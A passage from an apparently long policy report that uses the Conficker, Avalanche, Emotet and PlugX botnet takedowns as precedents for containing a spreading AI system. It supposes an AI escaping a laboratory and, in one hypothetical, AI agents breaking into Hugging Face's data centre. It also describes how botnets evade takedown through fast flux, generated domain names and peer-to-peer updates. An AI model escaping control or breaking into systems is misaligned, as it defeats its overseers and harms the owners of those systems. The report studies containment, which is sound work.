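The calculation assumes that every machine stays online long enough to make its 500 tries, which took more than four hours in SRI's tests. If many machines were switched off, the author would have reached fewer. It also assumes that machines choose independently and that the author's servers can handle the load. The even split is also approximate, because a country with two suffixes, such as Bolivia, had about twice as many names as a country with one.

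The real number could also have been higher, because version C machines could pass updates to one another. Even 1% of a million machines is 10,000, and each of those could have distributed the author's new code.

### Asking more than 100 registries

Country registries generally had no formal relationship with ICANN and often had to follow local law, as SecurityWeek noted. ICANN could only ask them to help, and it had never tried to contact all of them in an emergency. Some of its contact details were wrong, and others led to people who had no authority to act.

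The group wrote the registries a briefing, which members called a "go pack". It explained the threat, why the registries had to act together, and what each needed to do. Language was sometimes a problem, and one registry accused ICANN of threatening it. Existing business relationships helped. Afilias, which ran .info, also managed the domains of about a dozen countries, including India, Honduras and Belize.

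The job could be small for a single registry. New Zealand's Domain Name Commission (2009) put 39,805 names ending in .co.nz on a blacklist from 28 March to 1 July. That is roughly 430 a day from the start of April, about the number expected for one of 116 suffixes. Another 162 names on the list already had owners, who all appeared to be legitimate, so the commission left those names alone. Anyone who wanted a blocked name for an honest purpose could apply for it.

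Canada's registry, CIRA, went further and planned to register a year's worth of .ca names in advance. The work wasn't easy even for willing registries. Ritchie (2009), who worked at CIRA, listed the problems country registries had met: no established channel for such requests, no mechanism for blocking names, no policies, no spare staff and, for some, lost money.

Ritchie also gave a selfish reason for a registry to help, which was that criminals would probably abuse its domain again if it did nothing. Unlike the owner of one infected computer, a registry had a reputation that depended on every name under its ending. That made it easier to persuade than a partner who would do the work while others benefited.

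### Did all of them help?

Accounts differ on how many top-level domains cooperated. According to the Microsoft case study that CircleID reprinted, ICANN had secured the cooperation of all 110 by 1 April. The Rendon Group found that the vast majority cooperated, but that a few said domestic regulations prohibited what the Working Group wanted. Others wanted a court order before blocking a name that somebody had already registered.

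A survey presented in June 2009 on behalf of CENTR, an association of country registries, suggests that fewer of these registries blocked the names. *Conficker Survey* (Van Roste, 2009) reports that only 32% said they had blocked the names or registered them for researchers, while 46% had set up monitoring and 25% had made extra checks on registrations.

Part of the gap may be because some registries that answered the survey were not Conficker targets. Only half of the registries at a meeting that Ritchie described that same week were targets. If the same share of the surveyed registries were targets, about two-thirds of the targeted registries blocked the names. People may also have meant different things by cooperation. ICANN said in March that registries were taking "actions appropriate to their particular situations", which could include watching the names without blocking them.

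Monitoring might have been enough if a registry noticed the author's registrations and cancelled them within hours. Otherwise, the author needed only one registry that left its names open to registration. The Rendon Group says the defenders blocked all of the names on 1 April, which is hard to reconcile with its own report that a few registries said they could not legally block them.

### Updates that needed no names

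Nothing visible happened on 1 April. A week later the author sent an update to version C machines without using the domain names.

Version C let infected machines exchange files directly. Each one searched the internet for others and could use another machine's network address to work out where it would be listening. Porras and colleagues found that Version C therefore didn't need a built-in list of other infected machines. Defenders thus had no such list to fill with false entries. The machines still accepted only code with the author's cryptographic signature, so defenders couldn't use the network to send a cure.

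The update, version E, installed a spam program called Waledac and a fake antivirus product designed to frighten people into paying for it. Version E was programmed to remove itself on 3 May and leave version C in place, which suggested that the author had rented the botnet to another criminal group for a month. The Rendon Group knew of no later attempt by the author to update any version.

Some members came to think the 50,000 names were a decoy to exhaust the defenders. Whether or not they were, the quiet on 1 April is weak evidence that blocking had contained version C, because the worm's author had another way to reach it.

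The evidence is better for versions A and B. A year after the worm appeared, between five and thirteen million computers still had one of them, and the worm's author seems not to have reached them after March 2009. He could exploit any gap, as he had shown three times that month. He may have lost interest or feared arrest, and The Rendon Group doubted that he had tried his hardest. But the defenders kept the names on these versions' lists blocked, working with the registries for only eight domain endings.

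### The missing governments

The US government contributed little directly. One member of the group described the government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". The government did fund SRI's research, which helped the defenders understand the worm in time. Several members also told friends in the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies what they knew. But the national computer emergency team, US-CERT, didn't join the group's mailing list until mid-March.

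Police agencies from several countries also followed the discussions but were unable or unwilling to contribute formally. Members complained that they gave the government information but got none back. Some learned that classified briefings had repeated their research word for word without crediting them. They also worried that a reader who saw the same unchecked finding in two places might take it as independent confirmation.

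Governments abroad were hardly more visible. In Van Roste's survey, 61% of country registries had heard about Conficker from ICANN and 39% from the media, rather than from national authorities.

Several members thought that the United States should support such groups without leading them, because its leadership would politicise cooperation with other countries. The Conficker case gives some support to this view, because registries in countries with poor relations with the United States could treat a request from ICANN as a technical matter between colleagues.

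A government that needed help with a system from its own territory might likewise get a faster answer if a trusted technical body delivered the request.

### Running the group

The group began as a mailing list for nine people, most of whom already knew one another. By late March it had at least 300 members, and they feared that the worm's author might be reading their messages. The group had little choice but to grow, because it needed help from registries and internet providers that none of the original members could vouch for.

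In mid-March the working group split its work among six sub-groups: core management, malware analysis, domain registration, sinkhole data, clean-up and public relations. About a dozen people made the main decisions by consensus. They could not order anyone to do anything, because a volunteer who disliked an order could leave. Nearly everyone whom The Rendon Group interviewed approved of the split, and several wished it had happened sooner, though the sub-groups didn't always tell one another what they were doing.

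Members also tried to control what became public. At the group's request, Leder and Werner left a section on Conficker's weaknesses out of the published version of their paper.

Almost all the members interviewed considered the main effort at least a qualified success, because they had kept the botnet's author from using it for a major attack. They judged the cleanup of infected computers much more harshly, and many machines stayed infected for years. Piscitello was more cautious about the whole operation, writing that it had forced botnet operators "out of comfort zone but not out of business".

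### A job with no end date

Blocking a name stops the botnet's operator from using it for one day, so the defenders had to repeat the work for as long as infected machines remained. They had no plan for ending it, and registries soon asked how long they would have to continue. Nearly all the country registries agreed, with varying enthusiasm, to go on until the end of 2009. Some then said they would no longer block names for version C, and some registry operators complained about the staff time and the uncertain legal basis.

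When The Rendon Group asked members what they would have told themselves a year earlier, the most common answer was to prepare for a longer fight. Several described exhaustion. One technical task involving the worm's encryption would have taken at least six months, and members didn't start it because they didn't expect the group to last that long. Members thought that a paid staff of five or fewer would have made a large difference.

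Piscitello concluded that blocking by list "does not scale". Conficker's author could add names and countries by changing a few lines of code, and each change gave the defenders weeks of work. Members of the group disagreed about what would have happened if two such worms had appeared at once. One thought the community would have managed somehow, and another thought one of the worms would have got past it. A third believed this had already happened, because the Zeus botnet, which stole banking details, had grown while everyone was busy with Conficker.

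The work was still going on in March 2011, when Ziegast (2011), in *conficker.[ccTLD]* told the country registries "We're not winning, but we haven't lost" and asked them for more help. He worked for the Internet Systems Consortium, a non-profit that was still collecting traffic from infected machines.

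## Seizing servers in many countries at once: the Avalanche operation

The Conficker Working Group blocked domain names and left the author's servers alone, because a group of volunteers has no power to seize anything. A police force can seize servers, but only in its own country. The investigators who went after Avalanche wanted to seize its servers and domain names and arrest the people running it, so they needed help from dozens of countries on the same day.

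### A hosting service for other criminals

Avalanche's two administrators, known online as flux and flux2, rented servers to criminals who infected people's computers, but apparently didn't infect any themselves. *Declaration of Special Agent Aaron O. Francis* (Francis, 2016), an FBI agent's statement to an American court, describes the business. Customers paid $150 a week, or $450 for four weeks. The administrators registered domain names for them and relayed traffic between the infected machines and the customer's own server, which stayed hidden. They also dealt with complaints to hosting firms. In a chat the FBI intercepted, one of them assured a customer that abuse complaints "remain with us".

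A stolen bank password passed through four layers of servers:

1. Between 20 and 30 first-level servers dealt directly with infected machines. The administrators changed these often, since they were the easiest to detect.
2. About half a dozen second-level servers collected the traffic. These stayed in place for months.
3. A central control server, for a time in Canada, sorted the traffic by type of malware.
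4. A back-end server delivered the data to the customer.

A technique called fast flux made the first layer hard to remove. When an infected machine looked up one of Avalanche's domain names, it received an address that was valid for only 300 seconds. It then had to look the name up again and got the address of a different server. Avalanche used a stronger version, double fast flux, which also kept changing the name servers, the computers that hold these address records.

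A hosting firm therefore achieved very little by switching off one first-level server, because the infected machines would move to another within about five minutes. Frank Lange, the lead prosecutor, described the same problem across the whole network in *AVALANCHE, eine der weltweit größten Infrastrukturen zum Einsatz von Botnetzen* (2016), a press release from his office, the Staatsanwaltschaft Verden in northern Germany. He said that when police disabled servers, others instantly took over their work until the operators had built replacements.

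### Mapping the network from Germany

The case began when police in the town of Lüneburg suspected that ransomware attacks on about 200 local victims had a single source. German and European accounts usually date the investigation from 2012, though Francis says it began in 2011. In 2013 Lange widened it to cover more than 6,000 similar attacks across Germany, according to Staatsanwaltschaft Verden's *Niedersächsische Strafverfolger mit J.D. Falk Award 2017 für die Zerschlagung der Botnetz-Infrastruktur* (2017).

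German investigators did most of the mapping from within Germany. Some of Avalanche's first- and second-level servers were there, and a court allowed investigators to monitor them. Because those servers communicated with the rest of the network, the investigators could identify servers abroad and watch for several years as the operators replaced old ones. Fraunhofer FKIE, a research institute in Bonn, helped analyse more than 130 terabytes of captured data. Researchers also worked out the domain-generation algorithms of seven malware families, so they could compute the domain names those families would use in future.

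But Lange said the investigators realised that Avalanche would be "impossible to stop without the help of other countries". They asked the FBI for help in the summer of 2015.

The FBI got court permission to record the source and destination of traffic on more than half a dozen servers in the United States. At one point it was watching four second-level servers, and each sent over 90% of its traffic to the control server in Canada. These independent data confirmed the German map.

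The Germans also gave the FBI the addresses of infected machines in western Pennsylvania. One belonged to a government body in Allegheny County that had paid a ransom of six bitcoin, then about $1,400. The FBI's lawyers later used this case to show that Avalanche had harmed people in the court's own district. The court needed to know this before it could act against foreigners, so the information from Germany helped establish the American court's jurisdiction as well as helping the FBI find servers.

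Police first planned to take Avalanche down in 2015. They postponed the operation to late 2016 so that they could identify the people behind it, according to Eurojust's *Operation Avalanche* (2017), a case report by the EU agency that helps prosecutors work across borders. The extra time helped detectives, who searched the administrators' chat server in February 2016 and then tapped it. But it also let Avalanche's customers continue their crimes. In April a fraudster moved $387,500 from a Pennsylvania company's account to Bulgaria, and the bank only just recovered the money by recalling the transfer. Responders to a spreading AI system would have much less reason to accept such a delay, unless a person was directing the system.

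### Eighteen months of preparation

While the police investigated suspects, a technical group prepared to take over the domain names. One of its main members was the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that collects data on infected computers and sends it to the networks they belong to. Shadowserver built the sinkholes and coordinated the registries, which took 18 months according to its *Avalanche* (2016).

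FKIE calculated every domain name that the malware might use over the coming year. The list had about 832,000 names, under 60 endings in 57 jurisdictions, according to Shadowserver's *Avalanche 1,2,3…* (2018). Version C of Conficker generated as many in 17 days. Because Avalanche's malware generated names much more slowly, it was practical to block a whole year's worth at once.

As with Conficker, the defenders had to avoid shutting down innocent websites. Some algorithms generated names that were real words, such as arbres.com (French for "trees"), and one malware family had the car rental site sixt.com written into its code. Le Pochat, Van hamme and colleagues worked with the prosecutors on this problem and described the work in *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints* (2020). In the 2017 round, the prosecutors had to check 2,542 names on the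 list that already had owners, and they judged 1,397 of them harmless. They had to decide without contacting the sites, because a visit might have alerted the criminals.

The operation also raised legal problems. Some countries worried about their sovereignty, since the servers were in so many places. Eurojust says discussions resolved this but does not explain how. Other countries pointed out that their laws did not let them seize "unborn" domains, meaning names nobody had registered yet. Eurojust's cybercrime expert answered that the names would have been "born" by the time police acted.

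Even finding the right official took work. The same expert supplied contacts in countries outside Eurojust's network, and an association of Ibero-American legal authorities dealt with Spanish-speaking countries, mostly in South America. ICANN had the same problem with out-of-date registry contacts in 2009. Avalanche's investigators had more than a year to solve it, compared with weeks for Conficker's defenders.

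### Why everyone had to act at once

Francis told the court that the operators could replace nearly all of Avalanche within 24 hours and had done so before. If police had seized the servers in one country on Monday and those in another on Wednesday, the operators could have moved everything on Tuesday. Police had to take away the domain names at the same time as the servers, since the operators could point any name they still held at a new machine.

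The FBI's declaration reached the US District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania on 28 November 2016, and the judge granted a temporary order the next day. The court's *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* required American registries to start no earlier than 13:00 Greenwich time on 30 November and forbade them to warn the defendants or reveal the order while it was sealed.

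Europol hosted the command post in The Hague, where the German prosecutor and police worked with officials from other countries and staff from private partners. Shadowserver says the work there lasted three days, and the partners announced the result on the afternoon of 1 December.

A week later, prosecutors told the court that somebody had registered several of the listed domain names before the registries could block them, and that investigators had found more names during the operation. The US Department of Justice's *Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2016) asked the judge to add both groups.

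Dozens of governments and registries knew about the operation beforehand, yet Avalanche's operators evidently didn't learn enough to move their network in time. That is encouraging for sharing sensitive information about a spreading AI system with many states, although this secret was easier to keep because it embarrassed none of the partners.

### What police compelled and what they requested

| Result | Number | How it happened |
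|---|---|---|
| People arrested | 5 | Police powers |
| Premises searched | 37 | Police powers |
| Servers seized | 39 | Police powers |
| Servers taken offline | 221 | Hosting firms acted on abuse notices |
| Domain names blocked or redirected | Over 800,000 | Court orders in some places, voluntary cooperation in others |

Hosting firms switched off 85% of the 260 servers after receiving abuse notices. Such a notice tells a firm that a customer is breaking the law or the firm's own rules, and the firm decides what to do. Avalanche's administrators had built a business on withstanding these complaints. They could replace the one server they lost to a single notice, but hundreds of notices at once, along with the seizures and the loss of the domain names, left them with little to rebuild from.

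The 39 servers that police seized may still have mattered more than the 221 that hosting firms took offline. Police had good reason to seize the control and back-end servers, which held evidence, and leave the easily replaced ones to hosting firms. But the published figures don't show what each server was used for.

Much of the action against domain names relied on court orders. Staatsanwaltschaft Verden reported 500 orders worldwide in its award announcement. The American order covered only registries in the United States. If criminals already held a name, the registry had to redirect it to Shadowserver's sinkholes. Registries had to block most of the unregistered names, and register and redirect the rest. Where courts could not help, Shadowserver and its partners relied on registries to cooperate voluntarily. Jörn Bisping, the police inspector who led the investigation, said that registries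 in Russia and China also took names down.

In 2014 Shadowserver created a non-profit, the Registrar of Last Resort, to hold malicious domain names that registries take from criminals. The Avalanche operation was the first to use it at full scale. The American court order allowed registries to transfer names to it but did not require them to. The registrar's standing in the industry also helped to persuade registries that no court could compel. A permanent organisation was a clear improvement, because the people fighting Conficker had to improvise.

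Sources differ on how many countries took part. Shadowserver counts 30 jurisdictions and Eurojust 29, while the U.S. Department of Justice says more than 40, including India, Singapore, Taiwan and Ukraine. The German prosecutors mention 39 partner states but say that the searches, seizures and arrests took place in 10 countries. The higher figures probably include everyone who helped with the investigation. If so, most partners carried out no raids and only supplied information, passed on requests or blocked domain names.

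The other totals vary less. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Dismantling of International Cyber Criminal Infrastructure Known as Avalanche* (2016) reports more than 50 servers taken offline, which may be an early count. The 2017 award announcement lists eight arrests, perhaps because police made more arrests after the action day.

### The legal channels and their speed

The ordinary way to get a foreign court or police force to act is mutual legal assistance. A prosecutor writes a letter of request, which usually goes through a central office in each country before it reaches someone who can carry it out. In 2014 the committee that oversees the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, found that replies normally took six to 24 months.

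The Avalanche investigators used letters of request, which Eurojust helped to draft and get to the right people. Lange nevertheless said that success had depended on cooperation "beyond the traditional means of legal assistance". The coordination meetings let officials settle their objections before the formal letters arrived. Eurojust's *Coordination meetings and centres* describes planning joint action days as a standard purpose of such meetings.

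A joint investigation team can be faster once it exists. Two or more countries sign an agreement under which their police and prosecutors investigate together, and members can then share evidence without sending a new request each time. The countries have to negotiate the agreement first, so a team suits a long investigation better than the start of an emergency. Eurojust offers a 24-hour on-call service for urgent matters (Eurojust, 2020).

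The Budapest Convention also requires each member to keep a contact point open around the clock. Countries use these contact points mainly to stop evidence from disappearing. One country can ask another to have data preserved for at least 60 days while it prepares a full request. An official may answer the phone within minutes, but the treaty doesn't oblige anyone to switch off a server. About 80 countries have joined, but China, India and Russia have not, so the treaty did not cover all the places where Avalanche's investigators needed help.

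The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, could eventually fill some of those gaps. It includes a similar network of contact points. About 70 countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, including China and Russia but not the United States. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth country ratifies it, and far fewer than 40 had done so by the end of 2025.

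### Whether these channels cover an accident

All of these channels exist to fight crime. Mutual legal assistance and joint investigation teams serve criminal investigations, and both treaties provide for cooperation on criminal offences and the evidence of them. The hacking offences that the treaties define require intent, so there might be no such offence if an AI system escaped from a laboratory through carelessness.

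The American order against Avalanche had the same limit. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion* (2016), the order rested on two laws that let the government ask a court to stop ongoing fraud or illegal interception of communications. Prosecutors had to show that the defendants intended to defraud people and were deliberately intercepting their data. A developer that had lost control of a model would be doing neither, so the government would need a different legal basis to order registries or hosting firms to act.

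Police could probably use the criminal channels at first, because they can investigate a break-in at a data centre before they know who did it or why. The American case named its defendants only as flux and flux2, and Hugging Face could report its break-in to the police without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. But if the originating state disclosed early on that nobody had intended the attack, it could weaken the legal grounds on which foreign police were seizing machines. A host state might have other powers, for example under its emergency or network security laws, but these differ from country to country and nobody used them against Avalanche.

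A hosting firm that receives a notice can usually disconnect a machine that is attacking others, whether or not anyone has committed a crime. The 221 servers taken offline through such notices are therefore a better precedent for containing an AI system than the 39 that police seized. But a notice is only a request, and a firm that ignores one may break no law.

### After the action day

The arrests were less durable than the blocks. Police in the Ukrainian city of Poltava arrested Gennadiy Kapkanov, the alleged leader, on 30 November 2016, after he resisted with a Kalashnikov rifle. Two days later a local court released him because prosecutors had failed to make the case for detaining him, and he disappeared, according to Kyiv Post's *Poltava court releases cyber-criminal suspect*. Fox Business' *Ukraine police say they've rearrested cybercrime ringleader* (2018) reported that Ukrainian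 police caught him again in Kyiv in February 2018. This time the court in Poltava ordered him held until trial, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Ukraine keeps 'Avalanche' cybercrime suspect in custody* (2018).

German prosecutors had identified 16 suspects at the top of the organisation and obtained seven arrest warrants. They expected that some of them would never face a German court, because the countries concerned had no extradition agreement with Germany. But Avalanche stayed down during the 15 months when its alleged leader was free. This suggests control of the servers and domain names did more to contain it than his arrest, although the loss of his colleagues may have helped.

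Keeping control of the names took further work, because the first list covered only one year.

| Year | Names | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 832,000 | First operation, under 60 endings |
| 2017 | 840,000 to 848,000 | Partners added the Andromeda botnet |
| 2018 | 854,000 | 78 endings; only American court orders were available |
| 2019 | Almost 2 million | The list covered five years, to 2024 |

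Andromeda was malware that criminals used to install other malware. The partners left it out of the 2016 takedown to protect an FBI investigation, according to Shadowserver's *Avalanche year two, this time with Andromeda* (2017), so its victims stayed exposed for another year. When the partners redirected its traffic, they saw about 2 million IP addresses in 48 hours.

In 2018 the partners could not get new court orders in Germany, where the case had started. The Americans obtained orders instead, and the German prosecutor wrote letters of support to registries elsewhere. The operation could continue that year only because two countries had the legal means to act.

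The partners could not acquire one Russian domain name in 2017 because an earlier action had taken it off the market. It later came back on sale to anyone, and Shadowserver bought it in August 2018. More than 2 million further addresses then began contacting the sinkhole. Shadowserver lost the name for about a month that autumn because of a mistaken abuse report in Russia.

The renewals were necessary because many owners had not removed the malware. A year after the operation, 55% of the computers originally infected through Avalanche were still infected, according to Help Net Security's *Andromeda botnet dismantled in international cyber operation*. Le Pochat and colleagues report that infected machines at more than two million addresses were still trying to reach the network in January 2020.

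## Removing the software from infected machines: Emotet and later operations

A year after the Avalanche takedown, more than half of the infected computers still had the malware, because police had dealt with the servers and left owners to clean their own computers. In 2021 German police tried to remove the Emotet malware themselves. They used the botnet's update system to send infected computers around the world a file that cut them off from the criminals and, three months later, removed Emotet.

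### How police used Emotet's updates

Emotet ran on several hundred servers worldwide. According to Eurojust, some managed infected machines, some spread the malware to new ones, and some served the gangs that paid for access. In late January 2021, authorities in eight countries, including Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Ukraine, worked together to take control of the network from the inside.

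The operation went roughly like this:

1. Investigators gained access to Emotet servers outside the United States. They found the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have caught the malware between 1 April 2020 and 17 January 2021. The U.S. Department of Justice put over 45,000 of them in the United States.
2. Around 26 January, police replaced the Emotet program on servers in their own country with a file they had written.
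3. Infected machines downloaded the file during an update that Emotet's operators had already scheduled. From then on the machines contacted police servers, and the operators could no longer reach them.
4. At 1 p.m. on 25 April, by each computer's own clock, the file removed Emotet.

The FBI's court statement doesn't name the country whose police swapped the file. Hasherezade and Segura, who analysed the file for the security firm Malwarebytes, cite a report that it was Germany. Europol later confirmed that the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, led the removal, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*.

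Machines infected with Emotet accepted the police's removal file because it arrived through the servers they normally used. The people fighting Conficker could not have removed it this way without its author's cryptographic key.

The three-month wait was deliberate. When SearchSecurity asked about it, the BKA pointed to its January statement, which said that police had quarantined the malware. They first wanted to identify the affected computers, to secure evidence and let users clean their systems completely. Police could see where an infected machine was each time it contacted their server, so if they had removed Emotet immediately, they would have lost the easiest way to find out who needed a warning.

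### What the file left behind

The uninstaller deleted the Windows service and the registry entry that started Emotet automatically. It also tried to move Emotet's program file to a temporary folder, but the move failed, so an inactive copy stayed on the disk.

The more serious gap was that the police file did not remove any of the malware other gangs had installed through Emotet. A computer free of Emotet could still have a program that stole passwords or could later encrypt the owner's files.

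Owners therefore still had to check their own machines, which could be expensive. A school district in North Carolina lost its network for about two weeks in 2017 after an Emotet infection. The infection cost the district more than $1.4 million, including virus removal and replacement computers.

To reach the owners, the investigators sent information to national computer emergency teams around the world. The Dutch police, who had found a database of stolen email addresses and passwords, set up a website where people could check whether theirs were in it. The FBI notified more than 50 countries, but only about hacked IP addresses at hosting firms, and sent similar notices to more than 20 hosting firms in the United States.

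Nobody can say what share of the infected computers the uninstaller cleaned, because the published totals differ so widely. The American figure of 1.6 million covers nearly ten months, so it includes computers whose owners had already removed Emotet. *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021), a notice from WaterISAC, the security information centre for American water utilities, puts the number still infected in April at roughly one million. But the BKA said that month it had redirected "more than 50,000 IT systems" to its servers. WaterISAC also reports doubt about whether the April removal covered any computers in the United States.

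### Emotet's return

Emotet came back less than seven months after the uninstaller ran. In mid-November 2021, researchers at the German security company G DATA saw computers infected with Trickbot, another gang's malware, downloading a new version of Emotet. The operators had set up new command servers and were rebuilding the botnet from Trickbot's machines. Within days the new botnet was sending infected emails again.

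Emotet had earlier been used to install Trickbot, and Eurojust had named Trickbot's operators among the criminals who benefited from Emotet. The police file that removed Emotet was designed to leave programs like Trickbot in place. Some of the Trickbot-infected computers that helped to restart Emotet may therefore have once been infected by Emotet, though nobody has shown this.

The January operation still forced Emotet's operators to build a new network and gave their victims most of a year without new Emotet infections. But the people who wrote Emotet still had the code and business partners with infected machines to spare. Cleaning every computer on the police's list would not have changed that.

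### Changing software on other countries' computers

German police changed the software on computers far outside Germany. The police announcements describe warnings to other countries but no requests for permission.

The legal objection follows from the Lotus case. A German court has no authority over a computer in Brazil, and the computer's owner hadn't agreed to the operation. If Brazilian police would need a warrant to run their own code on that computer, it is hard to see why German police should need no authorization there.

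American officials seem to have anticipated the problem. The FBI stressed that "foreign law enforcement agents, not FBI agents" had replaced the file, and that the server was overseas. On this view, police changed one file on a server in their own country, as they were entitled to do, and the infected computers then fetched it. The U.S. Department of Justice added that the operation affected only what Emotet's operators had installed, not the owners' own information.

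The location of the server is a weak defence of the police operation, because the police knew their file would run on computers abroad and wrote it for that purpose. Emotet's operators also put a file on a server and waited for computers to fetch it, and few would say that this excuses them.

A better defence is that the file did almost no harm. Canada's position on remote activity with negligible effects would support this. However, the defence depends on the code working properly, and the uninstaller's failed attempt to move a file shows that police code can contain mistakes. That mistake was harmless, but a worse one could have damaged computers in dozens of countries at once.

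The question is simpler inside one country. Earlier in April 2021, the FBI deleted hundreds of web shells, small programs that give an intruder remote access, from hacked email servers in the United States. It had a court's permission but didn't ask the owners, and no other country was involved.

Emotet is the best evidence from botnets that a state can reach machines abroad without help from the countries they are in. German police reached them from servers in Germany, and no protest from any government appears in accounts of the operation. But the police needed foreign partners to capture the rest of the network, and they could clean the machines only because the machines were already contacting servers for instructions. Host states also had little reason to object when Germany removed a criminal gang's software, though they might object to code from the government whose laboratory had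 caused the problem.

### PlugX: asking each country first

A French-led operation against PlugX in 2024 and early 2025 took the opposite approach to consent. PlugX is a program for controlling computers remotely, and hackers linked to the Chinese state have used it since at least 2008. One version copies itself onto USB sticks and infects the next computer they are plugged into. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the Chinese government paid a group called Mustang Panda to develop this version.

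Machines infected with PlugX contacted a fixed IP address for commands that the hackers had stopped using. In September 2023 the French security firm Sekoia took control of that address for $7 and began receiving about 1,000 requests a second. Its researchers reported at a conference that over six months they counted requests from 2.5 million IP addresses in more than 170 countries, with 90,000 to 100,000 addresses on a typical day (Aimé and Meslay (2024), in *Unplugging PlugX*).

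Sekoia could also send orders. PlugX encrypted its messages with a key in two parts, one written into the malware and the other supplied by the server, so Sekoia now had both. The malware didn't check for a signature. Aimé and Meslay described two ways to remove it:

- PlugX has a built-in command to delete itself. A single reply from the server triggers it, and the same reply works on every computer. But any infected USB stick stays infected.
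- Six replies can install and run a small cleaning program, which also cleans a stick if one is plugged in at the time. This is much more intrusive, because the program deletes data on the stick and moves the owner's folders.

The operation mainly used the self-delete command. Neither method could reach computers without an internet connection or sticks lying in a drawer.

Because of the legal difficulties, Sekoia left the decision to national authorities, which Aimé and Meslay called "sovereign disinfection". In a week, the company built a website where officials could log in, see the infections in their country, and choose which networks to clean. The Paris prosecutor's office and the French gendarmerie supervised the work, and Europol helped offer it to other countries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports how many countries took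 part.

| Stage | Countries |
|---|---|
| Sekoia saw infected addresses | More than 170 |
| Asked for data on their infections | 34 |
| Expressed interest in removal | 22 |
| Removal took place | 10 |

More than three times as many countries wanted the data as went through with removal. A government can pass a list of infected addresses to internet providers under ordinary rules, but it needs a legal basis to let a foreign company's server delete files on its citizens' computers. It is less clear why more than 130 countries did not respond. Some governments may have missed Sekoia's public appeal or had nobody free to deal with it.

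Sekoia told The Hacker News (2024) that most of the countries that asked for removal were not among those with the most infections. Some also limited removal to particular networks. In a one-day count that The Record reported, about 15 countries had over 80% of the infections, with Nigeria, India, Iran, Indonesia and the United States at the top. Sekoia sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 addresses, or about one address for every 18 that had contacted its server on a typical day.

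The United States was an exception among the heavily infected countries. The FBI tested the self-delete command and then obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024, to use it on American computers. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. If Sekoia's total includes these, the other countries cleaned very few machines.

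The FBI gave American owners no choice and told them only afterwards, through their internet providers. It gave no warning because the hackers might have changed the malware in response, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*. The PlugX operation therefore solved the problem of consent between states but left each state to decide whether to give its own citizens a choice.

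Asking first also delayed the removals, which began on 18 July 2024, ten months after Sekoia took over the address. Within about a week they had helped around a hundred victims in six European countries. The delay probably did little harm because nobody was controlling the botnet. A similar delay would matter far more if the infected machines were still doing damage.

### How long machines stay infected

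Without remote removal, a clean-up depends on owners, antivirus programs and internet providers. Conficker is an unusually good test of how well this works, because its author had abandoned it and the defenders' sinkholes kept recording infected machines. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014 to compare 62 countries. After six years, nearly a million machines still had the worm.

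The researchers counted the average number of addresses that contacted the sinkholes each hour and divided it by the number of broadband subscribers in the country. In almost every country infections rose, levelled off around the end of 2010, and then fell by a roughly constant percentage. For the decline they used the formula

infections(*t*) = *H* × e^(−γ(*t* − *t*ₚ))

where *H* is the number at the peak, *t*ₚ is the week of the peak, and γ is the rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009 a week, which means that infections fell by 37% a year. In the slowest countries they fell by about 23% a year and in the fastest by more than 50%.

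The last two columns below are new calculations from the formula. They assume that the decline continues at the same rate.

| Country | Decline per year | Time to halve | Time to fall by 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 23% | 2.7 years | 18 years |
| Median | 37% | 1.5 years | 10 years |
| Fast | 50% | 1 year | 7 years |

Some of this decline came from people throwing away old computers rather than cleaning them. In many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than the versions of Windows it ran on, so owners of infected machines were apparently less likely than other people to upgrade.

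Several countries, including Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, had set up national programmes to speed up removal. Germany's used sinkhole data to find infected customers, warned them through their internet providers, and offered free removal tools and a call centre. Asghari and colleagues expected infections to fall faster in countries with these programmes, but found no visible difference. A statistical test gave a p-value of 0.54, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time.

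This result is disappointing, but it doesn't prove that warning people is useless. The test compared so few programmes that it could easily have missed a modest effect. Staff of the German programme said that much of the country's response to Conficker had happened before the programme opened in 2010. Internet providers may also have ignored the warnings about Conficker because the defenders had already cut the botnet off. Finland, which has had a system for notifying infected customers and cleaning their machines since 2005, had consistently low infection rates.

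Two North American internet providers told the researchers that when they did warn customers, some ignored repeated messages, and others cleaned their computers but soon caught the worm again. Both providers had done comparatively well at keeping peak infections down.

Unlicensed software and a country's level of computing skills and infrastructure mattered more, at least for how bad the outbreak became. Together they accounted for 78% of the variation in peak infections among users of vulnerable Windows versions. Among countries with similar computing skills and infrastructure, those with high piracy rates had a peak 5.5 times as high as those with low rates. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable their copy. Asghari and colleagues therefore recommended sending security updates to every machine, licensed or not,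 because this cleans computers whose owners will never read a warning.

Internet providers that ignored Conficker because it was harmless were also making a mistake, since a computer that has kept one worm for years is probably open to other malware. The researchers compared Conficker's sinkhole records with those of GameOver Zeus, a more dangerous botnet active at the time, and found that 15% of the addresses with GameOver Zeus also had Conficker. A stricter day-by-day comparison gave 6%, which is still high for two infections that each affected a small share of internet users.

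### How quickly operators rebuild

Since 2024, police in Europe and North America have mostly carried out takedowns in series. Operation Endgame targets the malware that gives criminals their first access to a computer, as Emotet did. Eurojust brings prosecutors together to plan an action week, and Europol coordinates the police during it, according to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026).

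| Round | Malware targeted | Servers taken down |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Bumblebee, Pikabot, Smokeloader, SystemBC, IcedID, Trickbot | More than 100 |
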